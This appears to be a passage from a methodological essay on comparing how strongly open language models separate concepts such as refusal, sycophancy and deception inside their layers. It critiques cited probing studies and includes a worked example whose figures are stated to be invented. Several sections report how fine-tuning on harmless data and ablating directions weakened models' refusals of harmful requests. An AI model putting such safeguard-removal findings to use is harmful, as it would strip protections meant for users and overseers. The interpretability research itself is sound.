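| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 6.16 | 19 of 32 | 0.59 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 5.08 | 46 of 48 | 0.96 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 5.01 | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral-7B | 4.94 | 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
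| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 4.71 | 46 of 48 | 0.96 |
| Starling-LM-7B | 2.65 | 31 of 32 | 0.97 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 2.52 | 1 of 32 | 0.03 |

Six of the eight models are versions of Mistral-7B with the same width and number of layers, so size can't explain why their peaks range from layer 1 to layer 31. Their assistant training and chat templates differ, and when a profile is flat, a small difference is enough to move the peak. Lee and colleagues also warn that an early peak can reflect the format of the input instead of anything the model uses to refuse.

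Overfitting probably matters less here. In a check on 14 models, d averaged only 0.07 higher on the prompts used to determine the direction than on held-out prompts.

#### Format and token position

Chat formatting changes both the size of d and the order of the models. Four models appear in both the ranking without chat formatting and the check of token position.

| Model | No chat format, last token | Chat format, last token | Chat format, average over tokens | Chat format, first token |
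|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral | 3.65 | 2.78 | 1.98 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.01 | 7.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.72 | 7.12 | 2.05 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 7.32 | 2.89 | 0.24 |

Nous-Hermes has the highest d of the four models without chat formatting and by far the lowest with it. Mistral-v0.3's d is more than twice that of Nous-Hermes at the last token, but the two values are almost equal when the activations are averaged over tokens.

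Without chat formatting, the last token is the end of the request, which varies from prompt to prompt and so adds variance within each group. With chat formatting, the last token usually belongs to the template and is the same for every prompt. As in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the last token of the request may mainly reflect harmfulness, and the last token of the template may mainly reflect refusal.

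At the first token, the model hasn't yet processed the request, so there should be almost nothing to separate. The d values of 0.20 to 0.26 are close to what you would get by picking the largest of many chance differences. With 500 prompts per group, the standard error of d is 0.063 when the groups don't differ. The largest of 320 independent values, for example from ten components at each of 32 layers, would then average about 0.2 in absolute value.

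Some of the figures are inconsistent. Mistral-v0.3 has a peak d of 6.16 in the eight-model analysis and 7.12 in the check of token position, although both use chat formatting and the last token. It ranks below Mistral-v0.2 (7.03) in the first analysis and above it (6.61) in the second. Llama's peak d of 2.44 is also doubtful, because a peak over all layers should normally be at least as high as the held-out d, which was 3.23. Lee and colleagues don't explain either discrepancy. A difference of about one unit between two models in these data may therefore come from the procedure.

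#### Similar arrangements, different depths

For four models, Lee and colleagues also tested whether the same prompts lie close together in different models. They used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the two models' centred activations, with one row per prompt, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale, and it works for models of different widths.

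At the models' peak layers, every pair of models had a higher CKA than in any run where Lee and colleagues shuffled one model's prompts (p < 0.001). The depth profiles of d agreed much less. Across relative depth, some pairs of profiles correlated positively and others negatively. Models can therefore arrange the prompts in similar ways and still separate harmful from benign ones most strongly at different depths.

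The shuffle test doesn't show how detailed the similarity is. It breaks up the split between harmful and benign prompts along with everything else, so two models could pass just because both separate the groups. Shuffling within each group would test whether the models share any finer structure. Raw CKA values are also hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA expected by chance rises roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With 1,000 prompts and several thousand dimensions, chance could account for much of the raw value.

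### Choosing which layers to compare

Layers with the same number may serve different functions in different models. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer, then measured how many neighbours two layers shared. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. Across all pairs of models, the best-matching layers were at roughly proportional depths.

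This is good evidence for comparing models by relative depth, but the match is loose. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 is 31% of the way through one model and layer 20 is 48% of the way through the other. When models differ greatly in size, their early layers correspond almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller. Layer 15 of the 32-layer Mistral-7B would then correspond to roughly layer 15 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, although their relative depths are 47% and 19%.

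The match also depends on the texts. On web text, the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B are similar at every depth, but on prompts that test instruction-following, their late layers differ much more. Prompts about sycophancy or refusal are probably closer to the instruction-following prompts.

Some processes don't occur at the same layer number or the same relative depth in every model. Busigin and Pinter studied twelve models and found that joining word pieces takes 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding, which represents the distances between tokens. It takes 5 to 10 layers in those that learn a separate vector for each position. The total number of layers didn't explain the difference.

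The best layers for a given contrast set can also differ in relative depth between models. The windows that Gao and colleagues selected run from 39% to 71% of the depth in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 53% to 100% in GLM-4-9B. A comparison at 45% depth would use a layer inside the Qwen window but outside the GLM window.

#### Each model's own peak

Using each model's peak layer avoids matching layers across models, but it favours models with more layers because the upward bias of a peak grows with the number of layers. In the earlier example with independent layers, the bias is 0.51 for 32 layers and would be about 0.60 for 80. The bias is smaller when layers are correlated, so it will rarely reverse a ranking of models by itself.

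It can still contribute to a false trend across many models, particularly since deeper models also tend to be wider. Gröger and colleagues examined 204 pairs of language and vision models, taking the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. These values had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Earlier work had interpreted this trend as a sign that better models converge on the same representation. After correction for chance, the correlation fell to 0.45. For a measure based only on which samples are nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after correction, so the trend was not entirely an artefact.

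Their correction repeats the search over layers in every shuffle, as the earlier test for a peak does. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the highest value doesn't remove the bias.

Even after correcting for chance, the heights of two peaks may not be comparable, because the peaks can have different causes. A peak at layer 1, as in Nous-Hermes, may come from the input format, while a peak at layer 22, as in Mistral-v0.2, may come from something the model has computed about the request.

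#### The whole profile

A whole depth profile includes early and late peaks, but reducing it to one number requires a choice of weights. Lee and colleagues do this in a score meant to indicate how easily further training could undo a model's refusals:

score = Σ (ℓ/L) |d_ℓ| (1 − |c_ℓ|).

Here ℓ is the layer number, L is the number of layers, and c_ℓ is the cosine between the contrastive direction and the difference of means between harmful and benign prompts. The weights ℓ/L sum to (L + 1)/2, so deeper models get higher scores. If |d|(1 − |c|) were 2 at every layer, a 32-layer model would score 33 and a 64-layer model 65. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this effect of depth.

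The published scores for the 16 models without chat formatting may already include such a division, although the published formula doesn't include one. The scores range only from 0.16 to 2.33, whereas a single layer at 80% of the depth with a d of 3 and a cosine of 0.16 would contribute 2.0 to the sum.

Even with that correction, the choice of layer weights can change which model ranks first. In two invented 32-layer models, P and Q, |d|(1 − |c|) is 4 in the first half of P's layers and 1 in the second half, while in Q it is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second. With equal weights, P averages 2.5 and Q 2.0. With weights proportional to layer number, P averages 1.8 and Q 2.5. For the eight chat-formatted models, the rank correlation with the published formula's ranking was 0.69 when all layers were weighted equally and 0.88 when only the second half of the layers was counted.

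The evidence that the score predicts behaviour is weak. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on harmless examples, which can weaken refusal. Five had initially complied with at most 10% of harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score of the five, and after 200 training examples it was the only one that didn't comply with every harmful request. Its compliance averaged 68% over three runs. If the score were unrelated to the outcome, the lowest-scoring model would still have a one-in-five chance of being the exception. Gemma also complied with every harmful request after training on 10 to 150 examples.

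#### The order of events within a model

Researchers can avoid matching layers by comparing the order in which different separations appear. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly parallel in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25. Agreement can therefore be separated from disagreement in early layers, while agreement with true claims becomes separable from agreement with false ones later. The praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both.

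They found the same sequence in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A shared sequence is more convincing than a shared peak layer because it doesn't depend on the models' layer numbering, but it doesn't show which model has the larger separation. Comparing sequences also works best for clear changes such as this one, since Henry's Concept Allocation Zone study found that the order of peaks can depend heavily on how one defines the main peak.

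### A worked comparison

For the size of the separation, a fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models, each in its own chat format, and keep only the questions that both models can answer correctly. Use the same rule for tokens, such as the average over the reply.
2. Split the questions into three parts, identical for both models: one to choose the layer, one to fit the direction and one to test it.
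3. Compute held-out d at the chosen layer. Repeat the fit with shuffled labels and subtract the average result.
4. Bootstrap the test questions, using the same draw for both models, to get an interval for the difference in d.
5. Repeat the comparison for several other concepts, including some unrelated to the behaviour.

Suppose the sycophancy researchers have 300 questions and put 100 in each part. All figures in this example are invented.

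| | Model A (32 layers) | Model B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 18 (relative depth 0.56) | 30 (relative depth 0.63) |
| In-sample d | 2.80 | 3.40 |
| Held-out d | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Average held-out d with shuffled labels | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Held-out d minus shuffled level | 2.40 | 1.80 |

The shuffled level is close to zero in both models, as it should be on held-out data, so there is no sign that related texts appear in both the fitting and test sets.

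The standard errors of the two held-out values are about 0.19 and 0.17. Both models read the same replies, so an unusually blatant reply tends to raise d in both. If the errors in the two values therefore have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.18, and the 95% interval for the difference of 0.60 is 0.25 to 0.95. If the errors were independent, the interval would be wider, from 0.11 to 1.09. Both intervals treat the fitted directions as fixed. To include the uncertainty from fitting them, the researchers would also have to resample the fitting questions.

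Sycophancy is easier to read in model A with a direction fitted to 100 questions. But in-sample d is higher in model B, which suggests that B has a larger effective dimension. The geometric mean of in-sample and held-out d is 2.59 for A and 2.47 for B, so the true separations may be almost equal. The same formulas predict that 1,000 questions would raise held-out d to 2.57 in A and 2.37 in B. Most of the gap at 100 questions arises because B's direction is harder to find with few examples.

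Other concepts provide a further check:

| Contrast | d in model A | d in model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic or candid | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Formal or informal | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Past or present tense | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Food or sport | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The gap in d between the models is 0.6 for sycophancy, the same as the average gap for the three unrelated contrasts. Model A has a higher d on every contrast, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the models differ in sycophancy specifically. If the other three gaps had been close to zero, the 0.6 would have suggested such a difference.

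Variance shares can be compared across models only if they come from the same kind of matrix, built from the same texts. Hollowell's comparison of Claude and Gemma was fair in this respect, because both shares came from the mean vectors of the same 171 emotions. Comparing them with Li and colleagues' shares, which came from only six contrasts, would be meaningless. Even when the matrices match, which model has the higher share can depend on the contrast set. In Kumar's deception data, the 27B model had a much higher top share than the 4B model for instructed false answers, but a lower one for role-play.

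In the 16-model ranking by Lee and colleagues, the top four are the only four trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. However, three of these are versions of Mistral-7B, so they are weaker evidence about this type of model than four independent models would be. Lee and colleagues present the pattern as a reason for controlled comparisons and don't claim that the training method caused it.

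### What a higher d implies about a model

A higher held-out d supports the claim that the concept is easier to read in one model than in another, at least for the directions, layers and token positions tested. It doesn't measure how often the model shows the behaviour, because researchers usually choose the texts and put equal numbers in each group.

A model can distinguish harmful requests clearly and still comply with them. Of the four main models in the SKIN-DEEP study, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest held-out d for harmful versus benign prompts but refused only 14% of harmful requests in a separate test. Gemma-2-9B had a lower d and refused 96%. Similarly, a higher d for deception doesn't show that a model is more deceptive.

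Nor does a higher d make a model easier to control. Lee and colleagues removed the contrastive direction at one well-separated layer in each of the four models, and refusal didn't fall in any of them:

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after removing the contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 96% |

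Other directions did have an effect in two of the models. Removing the first principal component lowered Llama's refusal rate to 2%, and removing the difference of means lowered Qwen's to 68%. Mistral-v0.3 refused too rarely for the test to detect a decrease.

The effect of steering can also vary greatly between models, even when a concept is easy to detect in all of them. Vennemeyer and colleagues could detect praise reliably in all their models. When they added four times the mean difference for praise, the rate of praise changed by 39 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, but by 9 points in Qwen3-30B and 4 in Qwen3-4B. Some of this variation may come from differences in vector length, so researchers comparing how easily models can be steered should scale the vectors to the activation norm, as they would when comparing layers.
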